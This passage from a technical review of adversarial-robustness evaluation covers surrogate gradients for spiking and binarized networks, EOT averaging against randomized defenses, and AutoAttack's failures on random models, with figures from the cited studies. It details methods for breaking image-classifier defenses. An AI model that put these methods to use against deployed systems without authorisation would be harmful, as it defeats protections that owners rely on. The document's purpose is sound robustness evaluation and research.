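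Their other key experiment has the same problem. As they trained the auxiliary network for longer, the average transformed image moved further from the input, and accuracy under BPDA with the identity rose from 30.6% to about 63%. With an adversarially trained auxiliary network, the average image moved about twice as far and accuracy reached 80.5%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The defense may have become more robust, or the identity may have become a worse surrogate.

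The transfer attack doesn't rely on a surrogate for the transformation, but it can overestimate robustness. Xiao and Zheng ran the same attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network and measured 77.5% accuracy, while PGD with exact gradients reduced that network's accuracy to 42.7%. Because the transfer attack missed the network's true robustness by at least 34.8 points, the new defense's 78.1% accuracy under the same attack is weak evidence that it is robust.

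Croce and colleagues didn't include this defense among their nine, but two of their techniques would be natural to try on it. An evaluator could average gradients over the intermediate images, or shorten the transformation during the attack while keeping the same classifier. Xiao and Zheng tried something similar to the second, but they computed the attack on separately trained models with three or fewer steps, which adds the difficulty of transferring an attack between networks.

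## Spiking and quantized networks

Every neuron in a spiking network contains a step function, so the gradient has to pass through a surrogate at every layer and time step. When a purifier sits in front of an ordinary network, by contrast, the evaluator can still differentiate the network itself exactly. The evaluator of a spiking network also has to choose the surrogate's shape. In one comparison, changing the shape raised an attack's success rate against the same network from 17% to 95%.

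### How a spiking neuron works

A spiking neuron keeps a running total called its membrane potential, $v$. At each time step, a fraction $\tau$ of the old potential remains and the weighted inputs add to it. If the potential reaches a threshold $\theta$, the neuron sends a 1 (a spike) to the next layer and resets its potential to zero. Otherwise it sends a 0:

$$v[t] = \tau\, v[t-1]\,(1-s[t-1]) + \sum_i w_i s_i[t], \qquad s[t] = \mathbf{1}\{v[t] \ge \theta\}$$

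Suppose the threshold is 1, half the potential remains after each step, and the neuron receives a constant input of 0.6. Its potential rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, then the neuron spikes and resets, so it spikes once in four steps. Raising the input to 0.66 does not change the spikes passed to the next layer. At 0.67, the potential reaches 1.005 on the second step, and the neuron spikes twice in four steps.

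The networks discussed here usually receive the same image at every step, for 4 to 30 steps. Engineers like them because binary signals can save a lot of energy on suitable hardware.

Training and attacking the network both require the derivative of $s$ with respect to $v$. Like the derivative of rounding, it is zero or undefined, so both use a surrogate derivative $g(u)$, where $u = v-\theta$ is the distance from the threshold.

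### Sharp and wide surrogates

Three common choices are the derivative of a rescaled arctangent, a rectangular window, and the derivative of a sigmoid $\sigma$:

$$g_{\text{arctan}}(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha u)^2\right]}, \qquad g_{\text{rect}}(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{|u|\le 1/\alpha\}, \qquad g_{\text{sig}}(u) = \alpha\,\sigma(\alpha u)\,(1-\sigma(\alpha u))$$

Each has an area of 1, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it taller and narrower. The table gives the slope at three distances from the threshold.

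| Surrogate | $u=0$ | $u=0.25$ | $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctan, $\alpha=2$ | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Arctan, $\alpha=20$ | 10.0 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Rectangle, $\alpha=2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rectangle, $\alpha=20$ | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, $\alpha=2$ | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Sigmoid, $\alpha=20$ | 5.0 | 0.13 | 0.00000004 |

With a sharp surrogate, neurons far from the threshold contribute little or nothing to the gradient. A few neurons near the threshold then dominate it, or the gradient is exactly zero. Both cases harm PGD, whereas uniformly small slopes would do little harm. The arctan surrogate has the longest tails of the three, so it is affected least.

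Making the surrogate very wide causes the opposite problem, because it gives influence to neurons that the attacker can't switch. Take a toy network with two inputs, both starting at 0, which the attacker can move anywhere between −1 and 1. It misclassifies the input when

$$m = 3\cdot\mathbf{1}\{x_1+x_2 \ge 1.5\} \;-\; 2\cdot\mathbf{1}\{2x_1 \ge -3\}$$

is positive. The unit in the second term is always on, because $2x_1$ can't fall below −2. The attacker therefore only has to raise both inputs to 1, which gives $m=1$.

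A rectangular surrogate has a nonzero slope only within a distance $r$ of the threshold. At the start, the first unit is 1.5 from its threshold and the second is 3 from its own. If $r$ is below 1.5, both slopes are zero and the attack doesn't move. If $r$ is above 3, both slopes are equal, and the surrogate gradient is proportional to $3(1,1)-2(2,0)=(-1,3)$. The attack then lowers $x_1$, raises $x_2$, and never succeeds. It works only if $r$ is between 1.5 and 3, and the evaluator can't learn this range from the network's predictions.

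### Attacking with the training surrogate

In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) write that attacks commonly reuse the surrogate gradient from training, and warn that this can make the attack ineffective.

The finished network doesn't use the surrogate to make predictions. If two copies of a network are trained with different surrogates but end up with the same weights, they have the same adversarial examples.

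Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several surrogates, then attacked each version with every surrogate, using a single-step attack with a limit of 8/255. Against the network trained with a triangular surrogate, the attack succeeded on 36.31% of images when it used the same triangle and 68.09% when it used the arctan. Against the network trained with the narrowest rectangle, it succeeded on 29.25% with that rectangle and 65.35% with the arctan. When the attacker could choose only among the fixed surrogates, just two of the five networks trained with a fixed surrogate were most vulnerable to their own.

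### How much the choice matters

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) made the most extensive comparison, in *Attacking the Spike*. They attacked each network with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adds momentum and reduces its step size when the loss stops rising. As in BPDA, the surrogate replaced the step function only on the backward pass. They used only test images that the network had classified correctly, and the perturbation limit was about 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded for a selection of their networks.

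| Network and data | Best surrogate | Success | Worst surrogate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 converted from an ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | Arctan | 94.1 | Piecewise exponential | 21.8 |
| VGG-16 trained with spikes, CIFAR-10 | Arctan | 94.6 | Fast sigmoid | 17.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Piecewise linear | 93.0 | Sigmoid | 64.3 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Arctan, piecewise exponential | 100.0 | Rectangle | 94.8 |
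| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Rectangle | 56.0 | Fast sigmoid | 34.1 |
| VGG-11 with HIRE training, CIFAR-100 | Piecewise linear | 95.9 | Piecewise exponential | 26.2 |

An evaluator who used the fast sigmoid surrogate on the spike-trained VGG-16 would report that the network withstood 83% of attacks, when it withstands at most 5%. The arctan is a decent default, but no surrogate is best on every network. The rectangle, for example, is the worst choice on the ImageNet network and the best on the adversarially trained one.

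HIRE, which trains the network on inputs with crafted noise, shows particularly clearly that the training surrogate can be unreliable for attacks. Xu and colleagues also attacked the HIRE networks with the spike-timing surrogate associated with HIRE training. It was the best choice on CIFAR-10, at 98.5%, but reached only 68.0% on CIFAR-100, 28 points below the piecewise linear surrogate.

These results don't separate a surrogate's shape from its width, since the tables give one version of each shape. The sigmoid may have done badly on CIFAR-10 because it was too wide, for example. (The printed formula for the piecewise exponential even grows with distance from the threshold, which is the wrong way round. It is probably a misprint, because this surrogate did so well on ImageNet.)

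### Trying several surrogates

When the best surrogate isn't known in advance, an evaluator can try several. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023) introduced an ensemble evaluation of this kind for spiking networks in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*. The evaluator repeats the attack with surrogates of different shapes and widths, and counts an image as robust only if every attempt fails.

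Schmolli and colleagues compared such an ensemble with the rate gradient approximation, an earlier attack for spiking networks that differentiates with respect to each neuron's average firing rate instead of its individual spikes. Both used ten-step PGD. For a VGG-11 on TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), robust accuracy at a limit of 2/255 was 34.7% under the rate-based attack and 25.8% under the ensemble. At 4/255, it was 16.4% and 8.9%, respectively. When 90% of the network's connections were removed, even a single-step ensemble attack was slightly stronger than the ten-step rate-based attack, with robust accuracy of 14.7% compared with 15.7%.

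Schmolli and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradient, on a pruned spiking VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It left 36.3% accuracy after 5,000 queries, while the strongest ensemble attack left 21.1%, so the surrogate gradients helped the attack. The ordinary network they had converted to make the spiking one had 19.3% accuracy under the same kind of gradient attack. That attack had exact gradients, so the 1.8-point difference shouldn't be credited to spikes, and Schmolli and colleagues say that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Under Square Attack, which runs identically on both networks, the spiking network's lead was 3.6 points.

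An evaluator can also switch surrogates during a single attack. At each step, Xu and colleagues computed an update with every surrogate in a set and kept the update that gave the highest loss. They tested this on pairs of adversarially trained networks, where an attack had to fool both at once. Against one CIFAR-10 pair, the success rate rose from 22.6% with a single surrogate to 47.1% with several. For most other pairs, the gain was between 1 and 7 percentage points.

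Both approaches apply one surrogate to the whole network at a time. If some neurons need a wide window and others a narrow one, every surrogate in the ensemble may have the wrong width for some neurons.

### Surrogates that adapt to the neuron

Lun and colleagues proposed setting the width from the network's own behavior. They measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the membrane potentials and use a bell curve of that width:

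$$g(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $b=0$, this is the slope of a single neuron's output smoothed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The surrogate is wider when the potentials are more spread out. Lun and colleagues shift the curve by $b=0.5\sigma$ because most neurons are below the threshold and the attack would otherwise concentrate on them. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded on 62.16% of images with this surrogate and on 28.23% with the rectangular surrogate used in training.

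Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, found the opposite order. On their adversarially trained network, the potential-dependent surrogate reached 69.31% and the training surrogate 75.38%. They suggest that earlier comparisons favored surrogates that make quick early progress, because those comparisons ran PGD for only 10 iterations, whereas theirs ran Auto-PGD for 100. That may be part of the reason, but they also used a different network and a triangular training surrogate instead of a rectangular one, so their training surrogate may have been better suited to that attack.

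Their own method is the Adaptive Sharpness Surrogate Gradient (ASSG), which gives every neuron its own sharpness at each time step and for each image. It starts from a measure of how far the surrogate has vanished at distance $u$ from the threshold:

$$G(u) = \int_{-|u|}^{|u|} g(t)\,dt$$

$G(u)$ is the share of the surrogate's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. It is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far from it. For the arctan surrogate, $G(u)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha|u|)$.

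The slope of $G$ never increases with distance, because a surrogate is highest at the threshold and falls off on both sides. $G$ is therefore concave, and by Jensen's inequality its average is at most its value at the average distance. To keep the average below a chosen limit $A$, it is enough to set

$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\mathbb{E}|u|}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right)$$

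where the formula for $\omega$ is the one for the arctan. With $A=0.87$, $\omega$ is about 3.07. A neuron that is on average 0.5 from its threshold gets a sharpness of about 6, and one that is 0.05 away gets about 61. ASSG estimates the average distance with a moving average over the attack's iterations, and adds a term for how much the distance fluctuates, which makes the surrogate a little wider.

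With this formula, a neuron that stays at a distance $d$ from its threshold has a surrogate slope of $c/d$, where $c$ depends on $\omega$ and the surrogate's shape but is the same for every neuron. ASSG thus roughly weights neurons by how close they are to switching, while still passing some gradient through all of them, which helps explain why it works. In the toy network above, the two units get weights proportional to $1/1.5$ and $1/3$, and the surrogate gradient becomes proportional to $(0.67,\,2)$. The attack then raises both inputs and succeeds.

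The theorem only limits how much the surrogate vanishes. It doesn't guarantee that the resulting direction raises the loss. Wang and colleagues call a sharper surrogate more accurate because its integral looks more like the step function, but the step function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a perfectly accurate surrogate in this sense would be useless. It also remains unexplained why attack success kept rising as they increased the fluctuation term, from 86.33% without it to 89.30% at the largest setting they tried. They had added the term to keep the vanishing within its limit, and they retuned $A$ each time.

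### Surrogate or optimizer

Wang and colleagues introduced a new attack, SA-PGD, alongside the new surrogate. SA-PGD varies the step size by pixel, taking smaller steps for pixels whose gradients have recently been large compared with their running average, as happens when the sign keeps flipping. It also limits the size of each step. To separate the effects of the attack and the surrogate, we can compare all four combinations. The figures are success rates in percent at 8/255.

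| Network | Training surrogate, Auto-PGD | Training surrogate, SA-PGD | ASSG, Auto-PGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 75.38 | 75.11 | 84.06 | 88.44 |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-100 | 88.22 | 88.26 | 91.60 | 93.19 |
| Adversarially trained, event-camera CIFAR-10 | 36.10 | 35.40 | 47.00 | 49.10 |
| Parallel spiking neurons, CIFAR-10 | 78.49 | 78.62 | 97.25 | 98.56 |

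Most of the gain comes from the surrogate. On the first network, ASSG alone adds 8.7 points, the new optimizer alone adds nothing, and the two together add 13.1. A better optimizer evidently helps little when the surrogate gives it a poor gradient direction. The most alarming result is in the last row, for a type of neuron without a reset, where about 21% of images seemed robust under the training surrogate but fewer than 2% survived the full method.

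The training surrogate is a weak baseline, though. Wang and colleagues reached 84.04% on the first network by combining SA-PGD with an arctan surrogate set to the best single sharpness they found. Tuning that one number therefore gives about 9 of the 13 points, and adapting the sharpness to each neuron adds another 4.4. For the four other shapes they tried, adaptation added between 7 and 9 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it added about 2 for every shape.

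The same experiment suggests that width matters more than shape. With tuned but fixed sharpness, the five shapes ranged from 77.90% to 84.04% on CIFAR-10. With ASSG, the range narrowed to 86.82–89.53%, which fits the observation that ASSG gives a similar weighting whatever the shape.

Wang and colleagues didn't make the obvious comparison between ASSG and an ensemble of surrogates. ASSG is faster, since 100 steps on 256 images took 15.4 seconds, compared with 11.3 for the training surrogate, and an ensemble multiplies the time by its number of members. But ASSG isn't always the strongest single method. When the network converted pixels into random spikes, an older attack that combines firing rates with spike timing did slightly better, at 63.60% compared with 62.84% for ASSG.

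These attacks also need far more iterations than most evaluations use. With ASSG, the success rate was still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, so ensemble results based on ten steps per surrogate probably overstate the defense's robustness. Adversarial training has the same problem. For spiking networks, it typically uses 5 to 10 steps with the training surrogate, so the network learns to resist a weak attack, as with thermometer encoding.

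### Binarized and quantized networks

Binarized networks restrict their weights, their activations or both to two values, and quantized networks allow a few more. Rounding the weights doesn't hinder an attack, because the attack leaves them fixed. If the activations are smooth, the evaluator can compute the exact gradient, so only rounded activations need a surrogate. A 4-bit activation has 16 levels, so it is a sum of 15 step functions, and choosing its surrogate involves the same trade-off between sharp and wide as for a spike.

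Binarized networks can also lose their gradient at the output, where no surrogate is involved. Suppose the last layer sums 512 activations, each 1 or −1, with weights of 1 or −1 and no rescaling, so the scores can reach the hundreds. If the correct class leads every other class by at least 120, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to any rival's score is at most $e^{-120}$, or about $10^{-52}$. The smallest positive number in standard single precision is about $10^{-45}$, so this derivative rounds to zero. The derivative for the correct class also rounds to zero, so PGD's steps don't change the input.

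Dividing all the scores by 40 fixes this. The lead shrinks to 3, and a single rival's derivative becomes about 0.05. The predicted label stays the same for every image, so the set of adversarial examples doesn't change, and any drop in measured robustness comes only from a better attack. An evaluator who tried one surrogate after another without rescaling would get a zero gradient from all of them.

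For small networks, an exact solver can avoid gradients altogether. It represents each binary unit by a variable $z$ that is 0 or 1. If the unit's distance from its threshold, $u$, can never exceed $M$ in size, the constraints

$$-M(1-z) \;\le\; u \;\le\; Mz$$

force $u$ to be positive when $z=1$ and negative when $z=0$ (apart from ties at zero, which need a small margin). The solver then looks for an image within the perturbation limit that satisfies all the constraints and gives a wrong class the highest score. It either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

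On the toy network with two inputs, the solver would first determine that the second unit can't switch off, fix its variable at 1, and then find that $x_1=x_2=1$ switches on the first unit. An attack with too wide a surrogate misses this example however long it runs. Larger networks are harder to solve because a network with $n$ binary units has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. A good solver rules out most of them early, but the time can still grow exponentially. Running a spiking network for eight time steps multiplies the number of variables by eight.

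## Averaging over too few random samples

A randomized defense can be fully differentiable and still defeat an attack. Each gradient the evaluator computes is exact for only one random draw, and the defense will use a different draw for its next prediction. EOT addresses this by averaging over several draws at each step. When the gradients vary widely between draws, an average of ten can still be mostly noise. If the evaluator averages the wrong quantity, adding draws may not help.

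### How noise hides the gradient

Let $\mu$ be the mean gradient over all possible draws, which is the direction the attacker wants. A single draw gives $\mu$ plus noise. Suppose the noise has a total variance, summed over all pixels, of $r\|\mu\|^2$. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides this variance by $n$. An image has thousands of pixels, so noise that is spread over many of them is almost at right angles to $\mu$. By Pythagoras, the average then has a length of about $\|\mu\|\sqrt{1+r/n}$, and its angle $\varphi$ to the mean gradient satisfies

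$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r/n}}$$

The table shows the result for $r=99$. The guaranteed gain is the largest guaranteed increase in the loss from one step, relative to a step along $\mu$. The last column assumes normally distributed noise and a mean gradient with entries of equal size.

| Draws per step | Cosine | Angle | Guaranteed gain | Pixels with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
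| 1 | 0.10 | 84° | 1% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 72° | 9% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 45° | 50% | 84% |

The number of draws needed to reach a given cosine is proportional to $r$, so no single number suits every defense. Ten draws give a cosine of 0.95 if $r=1$ and 0.10 if $r=1{,}000$. An evaluator can estimate $r$ by averaging two separate sets of $n$ draws at the same image, because the cosine between the two averages is about $1/(1+r/n)$. If two averages of ten draws have a cosine of 0.09, then $r$ is about 100.

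### Trading draws for steps

An attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step takes as much compute as one with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. If the steps are small, the image and the mean gradient barely change from one step to the next, so the errors of successive steps cancel in much the same way as the errors of several draws within a step.

The step size matters because PGD clips each pixel to its permitted range. With $r=99$ and one draw per step, a pixel moves the right way 54% of the time. Suppose it can move up to 8 brightness levels from its starting value in either direction. With steps of 2 levels, it wanders across the range, and its long-run average is only about 2 levels in the right direction. With steps of 0.1 levels, it settles at about 7.4 levels, but takes about 1,000 steps to get there.

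Momentum also averages over steps, since it follows a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. With a momentum constant of 0.9, the running average is about as noisy as an average of 19 independent draws, and with 0.99, about as noisy as an average of 199. The older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the image, though, so a high constant works well only if the image changes slowly.

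### Two early evaluations

Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP), one of the nine defenses in the 2018 survey, switches off a random subset of neurons in every layer and scales up the rest to compensate. Its designers attacked it with a single step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and summed the gradients from ten draws at each step. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the defense divided by numbers very close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at $\epsilon=0.015$ and to 0% at $\epsilon=0.031$.

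Another defense from the survey resizes an ImageNet photograph of 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position and pads it with zeros to 331 × 331. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible.

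Drawing new random patterns at every step makes such an attack feasible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% at $\epsilon=0.031$, and made the model predict a wrong class of their choosing on every image. Using thirty new patterns at each step takes no more computation than reusing thirty fixed ones, but gives 30,000 draws over 1,000 steps. With a fixed set, extra steps only fit the attack to those particular patterns, much as a network trained on thirty photographs overfits to them.

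### Defenses that fall to one draw per step

These results made EOT a standard requirement for evaluating random defenses. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether EOT had been necessary. They reran five attacks by Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues with a single draw per step, in some cases using more or smaller steps. The table gives the number of gradient computations per image and the success rate for each attack.

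| Defense | Cost with EOT | Success | Cost with one draw | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic Activation Pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Activations that keep only the largest values | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector that adds random noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

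(The fourth defense isn't random. The original attack averaged over random changes to the image because the loss is so jagged.)

So the main fault in the original SAP evaluation was probably the single step, perhaps together with the numerical instability. Gao and colleagues explain their results by the averaging that happens across steps, and conclude that most of these defenses aren't random enough to need EOT. Averaging across steps doesn't seem to explain the result for the resizing defense, where the step size was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 but the permitted range for a pixel was only about 0.06 wide. A sign step of that size moves each pixel to one end of its range regardless of the earlier steps, so nothing accumulates. The attack must have succeeded because a single draw already gave a good direction, which means that $r$ was small.

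EOT did help against stronger randomness. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the predictions. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, one draw per step worked well given enough steps. At 0.5, an attack aiming for a particular wrong class succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws, but on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw, which took the same amount of computation.

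Gao and colleagues recommend tuning a standard attack before adding EOT, which is sensible for finding the simplest attack that breaks a defense. But if an attack with one draw per step fails, that is weak evidence that the defense is robust, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the defense has enough randomness to hide the gradient.

### A tuned defense that withstood plain EOT

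After their gradient-approximation experiment on the rebuilt BaRT, Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defense of this kind they could from a pool of 33 transformations, all with usable derivatives. An automated search adjusted each transformation's strength or how often the defense applied it. Every trial trained a network and attacked it, and one search took about two days. The finished defense classifies 20 randomly transformed copies of an image and averages the predicted probabilities.

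The next table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 images, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for Imagenette. After each attack, the researchers ran the defense ten times on the attacked images and averaged the results.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12 | 89.04 |
| Standard EOT | 33.83 | 70.79 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13 | 85.46 |
| Improved attack | 29.91 | 6.34 |

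On Imagenette, an evaluator using the standard EOT attack would have reported 70.79% robust accuracy for a defense whose true robust accuracy is at most 6.34%. On CIFAR-10, the same mistake would have overstated robust accuracy by only four points. Standard EOT can therefore be nearly adequate on one dataset and useless on another, even for defenses built the same way.

Too few draws would be the obvious explanation, but the numbers don't support it. Sitawarin and colleagues varied the steps and the draws separately on Imagenette:

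| Quantity the attack raises | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy (standard EOT) | 82.34 | 73.36 | 71.70 | 74.81 | 74.46 | 76.06 |
| Cross-entropy of average probabilities | 82.37 | 71.05 | 65.06 | 73.82 | 70.71 | 68.51 |
| Lead of the best wrong class in average scores | 80.67 | 66.11 | 58.26 | 70.67 | 66.59 | 62.48 |

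The columns that vary the steps use ten draws, and the columns that vary the draws use 200 steps. Quadrupling the draws does not make standard EOT stronger. In the other two rows, every increase makes the attack stronger.

The sample-size formula makes the flat row even more surprising. Sitawarin and colleagues report that the signs of the gradient entries had a variance of 0.97 for standard EOT. A sign is always plus or minus one, so the squared mean must be about 0.03 and $r$ roughly 32. Going from ten to twenty draws should then raise the cosine from 0.49 to 0.62 and the guaranteed gain per step by more than half. Evidently, the extra draws improved the attack's estimate of its average without making the attack more effective.

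### Where to put the average

Standard EOT computes the loss for each draw and averages the losses, whereas the defense averages its outputs and then picks a class. The difference matters because cross-entropy weights the draws very unevenly. If the network gives the correct class a probability $p$ on some draw, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$. Suppose the network is right with $p=0.99$ on seven of ten draws and wrong with $p=0.1$ on the other three. The seven have a combined weight of 0.07 and the three have 2.7, so about 97% of the gradient's weight goes to draws that the network already misclassifies.

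The attacker can avoid this by averaging the raw scores $F_j$ of each class over the draws and raising

$$\max_{j\neq y} F_j - F_y$$

where $y$ is the correct class. This is the last row of the table. Every draw now has the same weight, including those on which the network is still confidently right. More draws make the estimate of this quantity less noisy, and here the attack does benefit. The scores aren't quite what the defense averages, since it uses probabilities, but a confident draw's probability hardly changes when the image does, so its gradient almost vanishes.

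Sitawarin and colleagues also changed the backward pass. In a ResNet, the signal travels both through blocks of layers and around them along shortcuts. They halved the gradient through the blocks, a technique from work on transfer attacks. The idea is that a random defense resembles a huge collection of models, so an attack computed on ten of them has to transfer to the rest. The result is no longer the exact gradient of anything the defense computes, but accuracy after 800 steps fell from 58.26% to 51.68%. Three other techniques for transfer attacks did not consistently improve the attack.

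The choice of optimizer made the largest difference. AggMo combines several running averages of past gradients (six here), each with its own momentum constant. Ordinary momentum was very sensitive to its constant, and AggMo spares the evaluator from finding the best one. The following figures are for Imagenette.

| Loss and backward pass | Optimizer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No momentum | 70.79 |
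| Improved | No momentum | about 51 |
| Standard | AggMo | about 23 |
| Improved | AggMo | 6.34 |

AggMo alone lowers accuracy by about 48 points, while the better loss and backward pass without AggMo lower it by about 20. That fits the earlier calculation, in which momentum replaces many extra draws. But AggMo with the standard loss still leaves accuracy at 23%, and reaches that level much more slowly.

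### Does lower variance explain the gains?

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the success of their changes to lower gradient variance, and their more successful attacks do have lower variance. But one of the changes casts doubt on whether this fully explains the success. Standard EOT picks a new set and order of transformations for each draw, while the improved attacks pick one set and order per step and vary only the remaining random choices, such as the angle of a rotation. For EOT, this change lowered the measured variance only from 0.97 to 0.94, but it lowered accuracy from 70.79% to 51.44%.

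However, the researchers measured how much the draws within a step differ from one another, and draws that share an order will be more alike. Ten such draws estimate the gradient over all orders less accurately than ten independent ones, because they cover only one order. So the 19-point drop must have another cause, which the experiments don't identify.

Using a shared order also complicates the comparison of losses, because every attack except standard EOT did so. Part of the gap between the first row and the others may therefore come from the order rather than the loss. The two lower rows are easier to compare because both attacks used a shared order. Between those two, the loss based on the lead in average scores beats cross-entropy by 7 points after 800 steps.

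The improved attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, which is too slow for adversarial training, so the researchers trained with 50 steps instead. On Imagenette, robust accuracy rose from 6.34% to only 8.68%, while ordinary adversarial training without random transformations reached 37.10%.

### AutoAttack on randomized models

AutoAttack did worse than standard EOT on both datasets, although it combines four attacks and used ten draws per step. One reason is that it stops working on an image after the first misclassification. This saves time without weakening the attack when the model is deterministic, but a random model may have misclassified the image only by chance. If the defense gets an image wrong 5% of the time, an attack that checks it 100 times has a 99.4% probability of finding at least one error. The attack then returns that image, even though the defense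 still classifies it correctly 95% of the time.

Early stopping explains only part of the gap between AutoAttack and standard EOT. Sitawarin and colleagues also counted an image as broken if the defense misclassified it even once while AutoAttack was running. By this count, which favors the attack, accuracy on Imagenette was 77.34%, still above the 70.79% for standard EOT. AutoAttack's search must therefore be weaker too. Noise may be part of the cause, because a noisy loss can make Auto-PGD reduce its step size at the wrong time.

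AutoAttack has a mode for randomized models, which runs two versions of Auto-PGD with 20 draws per step. It did even worse, leaving the defense with 88.62% accuracy on the finished images, less than half a point below its accuracy with no attack.

### What counts as a successful attack

As with diffusion purification, the measured robustness of any random defense depends on what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the defense misclassifies an attacked image with probability $q$, independently on each run. The table gives the chance that the attack counts as a success under four rules.

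| Rule | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a single run | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong on at least one of ten runs | 65% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Wrong on at least six of ten runs | 0.01% | 38% | 99.8% |
| Wrong on all ten runs | 0% | 0.1% | 35% |

Averaging the single-run rule's results over many images and runs gives the usual robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues also applied the rule that is strictest for the attacker, which credits the defense for an image if it classifies it correctly in at least one of ten runs. Resizing and padding still had 0% accuracy, and SAP had less than 10%. Results like these make it unlikely that the attacker was just lucky.

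*Stochastic Security* (2020) makes that objection on behalf of defenders. It argues that attackers should target the defense's average output over all draws, which is a deterministic classifier, and use enough draws to estimate it before they declare success. It puts the number of draws used in practice at around 10 to 30. The objection is fair for a defense that averages over many draws when deployed, but a system that makes one draw per prediction doesn't run the average classifier.

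Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, looked at an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same image until one attempt works. If the designer fixes the random numbers once, the answer to a given image never changes and repetition gains nothing. On average over images, the two versions are equally accurate on the first attempt, so from the second attempt on the random version can only be worse. The researchers confirmed this for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. Even with votes over 100 copies, repetition lowered accuracy below that of the fixed version. (The comparison is a little kind to the fixed version. An attacker who can alter the image slightly between attempts gets new answers from it too.)

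Fixing the random numbers also helps an evaluator, because it removes the sampling noise from the gradient. Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers test a deterministic version alongside the random one. For randomized smoothing, PGD did about equally well against both once the defense used at least five noisy copies, so the randomness added little. For a diffusion purifier, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 88% to 67% under the same kind of attack. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The 21-point drop could reflect real protection from the randomness, or noise could have weakened the attack on the random version.

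The way an evaluator reports robustness can also make randomness look useful. In a toy problem from the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, each input is a number drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 or 1, and the classifier guesses the centre from the sign. The attacker can move the number by up to 1. Of the inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack, 59.4% stay right under attack. Adding random noise with a mean of 1 raises this rate to 70.4%, but lowers clean accuracy from 84.1% to 71.1%. Multiplying each rate by the matching clean accuracy shows that exactly half of all inputs are classified correctly under attack, with or without the noise. The rate rises only because the noise makes the classifier get more inputs wrong before any attack, and the rate leaves those inputs out.

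### How recent evaluations choose the number of draws

Designers often justify their number of draws by showing that more make no difference. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) settled on ten because larger numbers gave no significant gain. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD and took this as a sign that the gradients were reliable. Such results show only that more draws don't help the particular attack being used. Standard EOT also showed little change between 5 and 20 draws on the Imagenette defense that later fell to 6.34%. Both papers may still be right, since a defense with little randomness would behave this way.

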